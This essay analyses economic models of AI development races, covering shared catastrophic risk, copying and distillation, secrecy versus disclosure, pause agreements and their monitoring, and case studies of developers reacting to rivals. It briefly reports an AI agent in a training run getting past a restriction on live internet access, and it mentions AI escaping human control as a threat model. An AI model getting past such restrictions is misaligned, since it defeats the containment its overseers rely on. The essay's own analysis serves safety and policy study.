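In the basic model, the loser's precautions do not matter. This fits the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, because the danger came from whoever tested first. The Moon race is a poor fit because a crash harmed only the side that crashed. The assumption also fails for AI, because a developer in second place can cause a disaster that harms everyone, for example by releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon while the leader is still testing its own model.

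Emery-Xu and colleagues cover this in an extension. The winner supplies a share γ of overall safety and the loser supplies the rest:

overall safety = γ × winner's safety level + (1 − γ) × loser's safety level

When γ is 1, this is the basic model. When γ is 0.5, both developers' precautions count equally. With no information and no luck, each developer chooses

s = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]/(2η)

with the usual maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1 the square bracket equals γ, so the safety level halves when γ falls from 1 to 0.5. (A race with a wide capability range has room to spare. If the formula gives 2 before the change, developers still take full precautions after it.) At an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, the safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the risk rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

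Developers take less care because they keep less of the benefit of being careful. If a careful developer wins, its rival's carelessness can still ruin the result, and if it loses, its care partly protects the rival's victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution. Countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, because a country keeps more of the benefit when it cuts sulphur. Risk also rises because the loser's precautions now matter, and the loser is usually the less capable and less careful developer.

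Their simulations for public information show risk rising steadily as γ falls, at a decisiveness of both 5 and 10. They don't say what this does to the ranking of the three conditions, but the case of maximum enmity without luck has an exact answer. As long as nobody reaches the maximum safety level, overall safety is proportional to γ in every condition:

| Risk at η = 1 and μ = 1 | No information | Private | Public |
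|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's safety counts (γ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Both count equally (γ = 0.5) | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Private and public information are equally risky before and after the change. In this case, the mismatch therefore makes the race much more dangerous without favouring secrecy or openness.

Extra rivals also reduce safety more when all developers' precautions count equally. If enmity is 1 and nobody has any information, the safety level with n developers is μ/n² instead of μ/n. With three developers and a capability range μ of 1.44, the risk is 84 per cent instead of 52.

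Gan's model has the same feature, since a catastrophe caused by one company wipes out what all of them hoped to gain. Three racing companies face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, compared with 6 per cent if a common rule set their research spending to maximise their joint payoff. When Gan removes only the prize for arriving early, the probability falls to 12 per cent. When Gan keeps the prize but has each company count all the danger its own research creates, it falls to 33 per cent. The prize and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effect, because a company that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large.

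These probabilities are illustrative and rest on an assumed 75 per cent. With an assumed 25 per cent, the common rule still lowers the figure to 3.8 per cent. Timing affects the contest only mildly, as a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of winning by just 2.5. Companies race anyway because the careful path takes 69 months, while the race takes 18.

Armstrong and colleagues answered this objection in a footnote. They argued that if a careless team causes a disaster first, it was also the first to build the technology, so it is the winner in their model. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar assumption. In their model, disaster occurs when the most advanced technology crosses an unknown threshold, so a rival just behind the leader adds no danger.

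Counting only the leader's precautions is reasonable for a disaster that depends on having the most capable system, such as an AI escaping human control as soon as it is capable enough. Even then, a careful leader may pass the threshold safely and a careless follower may reach it six months later. For misuse, the follower's precautions clearly matter, because an attacker can choose the least protected AI system. The basic model therefore understates the risk for AI, and by more for misuse than for loss of control.

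### Safety work that pays for itself

In the model, each additional unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. The Moon race did not fit this assumption well, because a programme could not win if its crew died on the way. The race to build the bomb fitted it better, although Soviet scientists gained both speed and reliability by copying a tested American design.

AI companies sell their models, and customers will pay for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice costs the agency money, so a safer one lowers its costs and helps it take customers from its rivals. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little,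 because it does not collect the full value of the safety it provides. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, so its results apply only to less serious errors, which matter least in the race model.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue more broadly that as AI output becomes cheap, the ability to check it will become a company's most defensible advantage. But they expect that people will be unable to afford to check much of what AI systems do. Companies would then profit from using unchecked systems and leave others to bear the risk.

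If a developer would have spent half of the time that precautions take on improving the product anyway, it gains only half as much by dropping them, which has the same effect as halving decisiveness. In the scenario with a year of precautions, a decisive lead of three months and an enmity of 0.9, the risk for tied rivals would then fall from 49 per cent to zero.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the opposing view that building general AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Both views can be true because precautions differ. Training a chatbot not to give bad advice improves the product, but delaying the next model until researchers understand the last one does not. The race model is about precautions like the delay, so half is probably too high a share for the precautions that would prevent a disaster.

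Developers may also respond to safer technology by going faster. Gan finds that if safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 per cent once companies speed up. Across the cases with more productive safety research, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. In September 2026, six American companies agreed to safety controls and outside audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan likewise expects the accord to slow development little, because each company remains as free as before to choose its speed.

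Developers can share safety work as well as sell it. A published method for detecting deception in a model, for example, would make every developer safer without revealing who is ahead. Other safety work may be harder to share. Hatz cites research on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, where the more complex technologies required close cooperation and a lot of trust because each side risked exposing secrets. Openness about safety methods is therefore a separate choice from openness about capabilities, and it does not change whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is safer.

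### Models that rivals can copy

In the model, each developer's capability is fixed, and learning about a rival does not make anyone better at building the technology. This assumption already failed for the atomic bomb. Spying probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, although the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors. The assumption held better for the Moon race, since knowing a rocket's design is of limited use without the factories to build it.

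An AI model is a computer file, so anyone who steals it has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Developers can also copy a model's abilities without stealing the file, by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers distilled the company's Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. Seven months later, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six Chinese companies and concluded that distillation was the core of their strategy and significantly shortened their development times. The agencies may be overstating their case, because their list of models that DeepSeek copied to train its V3 and R1 models includes GPT-5, which came out months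 after R1.

Sometimes a rival can reproduce an advance after learning only that it is possible. In Arbel and Tokson's example, OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024 that letting a model reason at length before answering greatly improved it. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew which approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

This undermines the assumption that knowing a rival's capability is separate from gaining it. If disclosure helps followers catch up, it also narrows the gaps between rivals, which makes the race more dangerous. In a race without luck, where precautions take a year and enmity is 0.9, narrowing the gap from seven months to four raises the risk from 35 to 63 per cent.

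The same reasoning shows that copying could easily cancel the advantage of openness. For two rivals whose capability range is no larger than their enmity, openness stops being safer if disclosure shrinks the gaps in capability by more than a third at an enmity of 0.5, or by more than about 5 per cent at 0.9. Revealing a promising method could easily shrink them that much. A test score alone probably would not, unless it was surprising enough to show that a doubtful approach had worked.

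Fast and complete copying has the opposite effect. Gan considers a case in which companies publish every capability finding immediately. No company can get ahead by moving faster, and each company's research adds to a danger that all of them share equally, so they slow down as much as they would under a common rule. Gan concedes that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. A developer that expects rivals to copy its advances within a few months has less reason to rush, but it still has some.

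Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, ideas about AI would leak fast enough to keep rival teams close behind. Secrets have always leaked, so some people would call this mismatch between the model and AI development minor. Leads can last where knowledge is not the bottleneck. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. AI depends on those chips, so a follower with a stolen model may lack the means to train the next one. That limits how far a follower can get by copying, but disclosure can still narrow the gap in the meantime.

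### Developers that misjudge their own capability

In the model's private-information case, a developer knows its own capability exactly. Rocket engineers could at least measure thrust on a test stand, but physicists working on the bomb knew much less about how far they had to go. AI developers are in a similar position to the physicists. A test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for, and METR suspected that Anthropic's earlier benchmark scores had understated what its models could do. Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because AI systems are taking on longer tasks faster than people can check the results.

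If part of a developer's capability is unknown even to the developer, that part acts like luck. It can decide the race in a way neither side can plan for, which makes cutting precautions a less reliable way to win. In the extreme case, the no-information condition, developers know nothing about their capabilities. With a capability range of 1.44, they choose the same safety level as tied rivals in a race with a decisiveness of about 2.8.

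Moderate ignorance brings the race only part of the way towards that condition. Suppose two developers look level, but each one's true position could be anywhere within a range of w months, and precautions take T months. If luck plays no other part, they choose a safety level of w/(2ηT), where η is enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a year of precautions, a four-month range gives a safety level of 0.33, and the developers take full precautions only if the range is a year. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.3 to 3 times faster, which shows how wide such ranges can be, although that estimate concerns speed, not present position.

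The benefit also depends on developers recognising how little they know. A company that trusts a misleading benchmark may cut precautions to overtake a rival that is actually behind. Tests of an AI model's abilities also help to measure how dangerous it is. In the race model, developers get exactly the safety level they choose, but a real developer that aims for 0.8 and misses a dangerous ability might get 0.6, unintentionally doubling its risk of disaster.

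Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the no-information condition as a lower limit on what developers know, since anyone able to build a new technology has some idea of how to do it. That seems right for AI companies, which still know far more about their own models than about other companies' unreleased ones. But poor measurement reduces the difference between public and private information, because developers cannot reveal what they don't know about their own models.

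### Directions and sizes

The table uses the examples worked out above, so the sizes depend on the inputs chosen for each and do not add up.

| Mismatch | Effect on risk | Example | Effect on public versus private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rivals, not two | Higher | 9% to 43% (tied rivals, η = 0.5, m = 4.4) | Weakens the case for openness |
| No finish line | Lower if leads are brief, higher if the race repeats | 83% to 0 if losing hurts for one year in ten; 9% to 38% over five rounds | Unknown, but sales make lasting secrecy impractical |
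| Harm from either developer | Higher | 67% to 83% (private or public, η = 1, μ = 1) | None in this case |
| Safety work that improves the product | Lower, though developers may speed up | 49% to 0 if half of it pays for itself | None known |
| Copying | Higher if partial, lower if immediate and complete | 35% to 63% if the gap narrows from seven months to four | Favours secrecy if disclosure helps rivals catch up |
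| Poor knowledge of one's own capability | Lower if developers allow for it, higher if it hides dangers | 49% to 20% at most (private to no information, η = 0.9, μ = 1.44) | Makes the two more alike |

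## When hidden progress makes it harder to slow down

Even with the corrections so far, each developer in the information model chooses its precautions only once. Real AI companies release new models every few months and can adjust their precautions as they go. One company can slow down, see whether a rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't.

In the one-shot model, news about a rival only changes how tempting it is to cut precautions. When choices repeat, a company also needs news to find out whether its rival is keeping to a slower pace. A rival that expects to be caught has less to gain by speeding up. Secrecy makes getting caught less likely, so it can be dangerous even between close competitors.

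### Two companies and a safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh built the fullest model of this kind in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). Two companies each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is its starting level plus everything it has added since.

Safety is a threshold that represents the progress of safety research and how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, with a probability per unit of time called the hazard, λ, which may increase with the distance above the threshold. During a pause, the existing technology stays risky until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both companies'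 profits.

Until then, each company earns profits at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. A company gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but equal progress by both still raises both companies' profits. The companies discount future profits at a rate r.

Pacing means growing capability only as fast as safety, at speed g, so two companies that pace at the threshold never face a disaster. If one is ahead, it waits at the threshold while the other catches up at full speed, and then they pace together. Racing means both always go at full speed.

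### When slowing down pays

The trade-off is simplest when the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. A company that switches from pacing to racing adds 1 − g to its speed. If both companies switch, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one does, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, because its rival does not speed up and offset part of the gain. These two numbers divide the possible hazard levels into three regions.

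When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the danger. When the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The companies prefer to pace together, but neither wants to pace against a rival that will race regardless. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, since even a company whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

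If the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, the same boundaries apply to an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so both outcomes are possible. A leader at the threshold is 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows down to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then paces, both companies are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 from racing from the start. That small loss is enough to make a leader race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

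Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because companies gain less by moving faster than the research. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes better than racing at hazards where the companies might previously have raced.

Pacing also has to begin early. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values in the example, two tied companies that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, they race, because they expect to lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting.

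Cooperation between companies is not always safe either. If profits grow fast enough to outweigh both discounting and the hazard, there is an equilibrium in which the two companies take turns developing beyond the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. This exposes everyone else to the danger as well.

### Racing unseen

So far, each company can always see its rival's capability. In the version with a deployment lag, a new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a delay of length L. Both companies know that they start out tied and have been pacing until now, but neither can see whether the other has since sped up.

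Each company paces until it sees that its rival has stopped pacing, then races forever. The threat of this response sustains the arrangement, but the lag weakens it, because a company can race for a time L before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival cannot close because both companies now run at full speed.

The paper gives a general condition for pacing to survive but no figures for the longest tolerable lag. For a constant hazard, its formulas can be solved directly. A company that broke away and was never caught would receive

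1/(r − α + βg + λ)

while one whose rival noticed immediately would receive

1/(r − α + β + λ)

and pacing is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)]. With the example's values and a hazard of 0.9, these come to 0.417, 0.345 and 0.400. Breaking away therefore pays if it stays secret for long enough, and the break-even lag is the point at which its value reaches 0.400. The table repeats the calculation for other hazards.

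| Hazard (λ) | Value of breaking away if noticed at once | Value if never noticed | Value of pacing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | 0.400 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Any |

Secrecy matters only in the middle rows. At a hazard of 0.4 the companies race even if they can see everything, and at 1.1 neither would gain even from a lead that its rival never discovered. In between, the tolerable lag is about seven times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6, because at 0.9 the danger cancels most of what a company can gain from a secret lead.

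Converting these lags into months requires guessing how long one unit of time is. With the example's values, profits grow 2.7-fold per unit when both companies race, which is a little slower than OpenAI's revenue has been growing per year. If one unit is a year, pacing can continue with a lag of up to about seven months at a hazard of 0.9, but only about one month at 0.6. The lag between American companies appears to be two to four months, which would be short enough at a hazard of 0.9 but too long at 0.6.

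However, the example uses an extreme discount rate, under which a dollar of profit next year is worth only five cents today. Halving the rate extends the limits to about 17 months and two and a half months. Patient companies give more weight to the profits that a disaster would destroy, so they can tolerate more secrecy.

The hazards are also extreme. A hazard of 0.6 per year means a 45 per cent chance of disaster in a year of racing, and pacing is impossible in the example whenever that chance is below about 39 per cent. Companies in the model accept such risks because they count only their lost profits, and their profits are growing quickly. People who run real companies would also lose their lives in the worst disasters. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing is easier to sustain if companies care about any of the harm to society.

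A short lag in seeing rivals' progress does not guarantee that companies will slow down, because racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag. Companies that expect each other to race may do so even if they can see each other's progress perfectly. Disclosure, for example through an outside evaluator, therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

### Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped

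*Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper also by Fudenberg and Koh, studies a harsher choice, in which a company that stops can never restart. If the companies can see each other stop immediately, that is enough to limit the race. The paper also considers the case where news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the company that stopped falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger.

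If the delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. In an example with a hazard of 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. With shorter delays both companies always stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first, so they may go too far before either does. They overshoot less as the delay gets shorter.

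So far this agrees with the September paper that openness helps. The result changes when each company suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. Rational companies can still stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news helps a company that stops first, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But it undermines the agreement to stop together, because each company can keep racing a little longer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

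In the example, suppose each company thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is more than about 2.3 units, rational companies can agree to stop together. If it is between 0.56 and about 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the companies can coordinate again. A modest improvement in transparency can therefore make things worse if it shortens the delay from above 2.3 units but leaves it above 0.56.

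With the example's values, this problem arises only if companies distrust each other almost completely, with the chance that a rival is rational between about 7 and 12 per cent. Lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.6 moves the range to between 34 and 42 per cent, which is more plausible. Companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is may well doubt each other this much.

The problem also depends on the stop being permanent. A company that can restart loses less if it trusts a rival that turns out to be racing, and it can threaten to resume if the rival does not stop. Most real decisions to slow down are reversible, so the September model fits them better. But that model does not include doubts about a rival's rationality, so it cannot show whether faster news would still backfire.

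### Laggards and first movers

Rivals can differ over when to use a dangerous technology as well as how fast to build it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a new technology over many rounds. In each round, both states see how much the other knows, then decide whether to wait or deploy, and how powerful a version to use. A state that deploys the most powerful version its knowledge allows is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. A state that has completely mastered the technology can use it safely.

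Close races are less dangerous when states can wait than they are in the one-shot model. If two states are tied, one that waits can expect to lose half the time. Suppose its enmity is 0.9 and an attempt now would settle the race, one way or the other, half the time. It will wait if the attempt carries more than about a 22 per cent risk of disaster. A state that is behind is less likely to win by waiting, so it has more reason to gamble. According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is capable enough, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. A laggard that has little hope of success, or doesn't much mind losing, waits instead, which makes the close race riskier.

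These results do not compare secrecy with openness, because the states always know each other's positions. Stafford and colleagues discuss what might happen if states could no longer keep secrets, but the effects they describe come from rivals acquiring each other's knowledge, not from learning who is ahead. A frustrated laggard might draw level and become more careful, but a hopeless one might learn enough to start taking risks. A state with a temporary lead might hurry to use it before it disappeared.

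*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a worse potential disaster does not discourage either side from deploying artificial general intelligence first. In the paper's model, the first side to deploy takes the whole prize if the system works safely, and both sides suffer equally if it doesn't. A disaster would therefore do a side the same harm whether it went first or second, so the harm cancels out when it compares the two options.

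For example, suppose the prize is worth 6, deploying costs 1, each side loses 10 in a disaster, and the chance of success is 50 per cent. A side expects a payoff of −3 if it deploys and −5 if it lets the other deploy first. Both therefore try to go first, although both would prefer that nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region".

The cancellation holds only if, when one side holds back, its rival deploys immediately at the same level of risk. If both sides could wait until the chance of success was 90 per cent, the winner's expected payoff would be 3.4 and the loser's −1, so even the loser would do better than today's winner. Tan's model rules out mutual waiting by treating the rival's acceleration as given. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, whether the rival accelerates depends on the companies' strategies.

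Tan also discusses reliable monitoring, but without solving a version of the model that includes it. A side that can see its rival is years from success can take its time. But if it sees that its rival is about to succeed, it may rush out an unsafe system. Monitoring would then reduce the pressure to rush early in a race but make the end more dangerous, unless the loser could expect a share of the prize.

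### Agreeing to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when two countries would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each country either pauses completely or races, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins. Both know the capability gap, and they choose once, at the same time. Unlike the information model, this model allows a disaster to be much worse than losing. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −C, where C can be any size.

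The paper describes four "worlds": both countries pause, both race, only the leader pauses, or each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Its formulas imply that if the countries are tied and decisiveness is 10, both race when C is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does when C is above about 8.9. Between those values, whether they pause depends on trust.

A known gap can prevent a pause that tied countries could have agreed on. If one country is known to lead by 0.2, the laggard will join a pause only if C is at least 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up. A simple calculation supports the paper's conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier. If the gap is still 0.2 but neither country knows which of them is ahead, both are willing to pause when C is as low as 0.7, because each has an even chance of being in the lead.

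That is an argument for secrecy only because a country in this model cannot break its promise after the pause begins. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause that countries must maintain over time. Each country can secretly resume development, and the other can detect this only by paying for monitoring. The agreement holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

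In Gan's illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up would take longer than six months because the follower had been learning much of what it knew from the leader's progress. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that broke the agreement later would advance faster. After two years, the follower could catch up in less than six months. Countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring only while they would have at least 6.9 months to respond, and after about 19 months they would have less. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months.

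Close rivals need more monitoring. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the one-shot model, knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous between close rivals, but they also most need to know if the other has broken a pause. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring. But inspections can also reveal military or commercial secrets, which might make a country refuse them whatever they cost.

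### Why the models disagree about secrecy

In all the models, a developer takes more risk when it badly wants to avoid losing and believes the risk will improve its chances. The models' conclusions about secrecy differ partly because different facts are hidden in each.

In the information model, two developers don't know each other's position, and learning it can show them that they are dangerously close. In the deployment-lag model, both companies know they are tied, but neither knows whether the other has since changed its behaviour. The moratorium calculation and Gan's scenario show the same contrast between countries. A pause was easier to agree on when countries didn't know who was ahead, but it is harder to keep when they don't know whether the other side is cheating.

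The models also differ in whether a developer can respond to what it learns about a rival. In the one-shot model, a developer that learns of a rival's capability can only adjust its own precautions for the coming race. It cannot reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one, so openness cannot encourage restraint. Fudenberg and Koh observe that the problem of observing and coordinating with a rival over time does not arise in the 2013 model. If the same two developers interact repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's.

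The two models also differ in what creates the danger. In the deployment-lag model, danger comes only from speed, so a company that sees its rival's capability can tell whether the rival is keeping to their agreement. In the information model, it comes from the rival's safety level, which nobody observes even when capabilities are public. Real developers can both speed up and cut safety. A company could keep to an agreed pace while secretly dropping the precautions that were slowing it down, and publishing its capability scores would not reveal this.

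The one-shot model is therefore a better guide when the outcome depends on a single decision that rivals cannot answer in time. The last weeks before a developer gains a lasting advantage might be like this, and Tan's final sprint shows why news of a rival could then be harmful. The model is also a better guide when rivals would race anyway, for example because they think the danger is small. There is then no restraint for openness to preserve, so its only remaining effect is the temptation it creates between close rivals.

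The repeated models are more relevant when development takes years, when companies can change speed during it, and when both would rather slow down together than race. Even then, each company needs to learn that its rival has sped up before the rival can build a worthwhile lead. A report of who was ahead four months ago may give close rivals a reason to hurry without telling them in time that one of them has pulled well ahead.

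AI development seems to have the features of a repeated game except the most important one, an agreed pace, which the American companies' September 2026 accord does not set. Until the companies agree to slow down, prompt disclosure of internal progress cannot help them check whether they are keeping such an agreement, but they can still learn from it how close they are to each other.

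## How developers and governments reacted to news of a rival

AI developers have not agreed to slow down together, but they do get news of their rivals, sometimes on a date that outsiders can identify. Their reactions to that news are the closest available test of the race models on AI.

An episode counts as evidence if a developer or government learned something new about a rival, then changed its speed or its precautions, and had not already planned the change. The last condition excludes the most episodes, because AI companies release something almost every month, so nearly any release comes soon after news of a rival. Speed and precautions are best considered separately, because a developer can go faster without reducing its precautions, for example by buying more chips or moving staff between projects. The United States similarly responded to Sputnik mainly with money and new organisations.

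The public record probably makes developers look more careful than they are, because companies have good reasons to announce a pause for safety but none to announce that they shortened their safety tests.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, cost far less to use, and was free to download. Everyone learned at the same time that a Chinese developer was closer to the front than most Americans had assumed. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

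OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 27 January that the company would bring some releases forward. Its next reasoning model, o3-mini, came out four days later, but on a schedule announced before R1 appeared. On 17 January, Altman had thanked the outside researchers who tested the model's safety and said it would be ready in about two weeks. Its release is therefore no evidence of a reaction. Other releases may have moved, but OpenAI did not publish their original dates.

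The clearer change was in how much OpenAI revealed. R1 showed users its full reasoning, and within three weeks of its release OpenAI was showing a fuller version of o3-mini's reasoning. Altman said at the end of January that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open-source AI, and in August it released its first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI gave up a precaution by doing so, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, although it had delayed the release in July to run more safety tests. The information model cannot represent such a change, because developers in it do not choose what to reveal.

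The American government's reaction to R1 is just as hard to isolate. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day R1 came out, but he had promised to do so during his campaign. Three weeks later Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, which was in line with the government's existing policy. In April the government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. That may well have been a response to R1, although the government relaxed the restriction within months. It was also an attempt to slow a rival down, which nobody can do in the information model.

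The best sign of weaker precautions from this period is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving some safety testers days where it had once given them months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to keep up with competitors, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. If competitive pressure was the cause, OpenAI behaved as the model predicts, but it was responding to competition in general rather than to a particular piece of news, and the change has no clear link to R1.

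### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. The announcement summarised benchmark results, so rivals could read about the model's performance as well as infer it. Fortune had reported on the leaked draft about two weeks earlier, so it is hard to say exactly when OpenAI learned what.

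Altman dismissed the presentation as "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gives vetted security experts access to its cyber-security tools, but the programme had been running since February. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on the simulated cyber-attack so soon afterwards that OpenAI could not have begun training it in response.

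OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.5 a week or two early, or cut short the last round of tests, without leaving any public trace. Ding, whose model is about safety warnings that spur a rival on, concedes that public records are not enough to tell whether the disclosure altered OpenAI's schedule. The episode meets the first condition, a dated piece of news about a close rival, but there is no sign of an unplanned change in speed or safety.

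### A rumour about mathematics

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a much better case because the company itself names news of a rival as a cause. Whether solutions to these equations can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that the company heard rumours on 1 September that two of the seven had been solved, and that same day set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones.

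OpenAI responded with a large effort. When a group of nearly 100 AI agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof about 88 hours after the work began.

The rumour OpenAI had heard was partly wrong. It concerned Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who were collaborating privately. OpenAI believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only after finishing its own proof that they had solved a version of the Euler problem. This resembles the missile gap, because OpenAI overestimated a rival on vague information and rushed to compete. If the two mathematicians had published in August, when they had their result, OpenAI would have known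 that Navier–Stokes was still open. It might then have felt less hurry, or it might have thought the problem still worth pursuing.

The rumour was one cause of the sprint, but OpenAI also credits a "step change" in the performance of the new model, which it had begun training on 28 August. A company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long. The rumour seems to have determined when OpenAI did so and how much it committed. In the information model's private condition, a developer that learns its own capability is high takes more care and hurries less. A sprint by a developer that has just discovered its own strength therefore does not fit the mechanism by which secrecy is supposed to cause danger.

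OpenAI reports that it kept the same strict safeguards throughout, including monitoring and isolation. The agents read a stored copy of the internet instead of the live one. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a similar restriction. Nothing suggests that this happened during the mathematics work. But because such restrictions can fail, a developer can take more risk without changing its precautions if it runs more copies of a stronger model.

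Mathematics is also an odd contest for a model of disasters. The first to prove a theorem gets most of the credit, so a small lead matters a great deal, but losing does little damage and a wrong proof harms nobody. The competitors could, however, give up quality to publish sooner. Alpöge and Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making their AI-generated proofs readable, but they published early instead. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the papers and blamed outside pressure.

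Information may also have leaked to OpenAI. Buckmaster had been using its tools for the project, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the resulting worry about whether researchers can trust such tools with unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use helped improve its models. If a developer uses a rival's tools, its private information may be less private than the information model assumes.

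### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have written down how they would react to a rival. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" level requires safeguards during development too. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer, to avoid what the framework calls "a race to the bottom on safety".

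The framework was still OpenAI's own approach when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, in May 2026. In August the company announced it would revise the framework.

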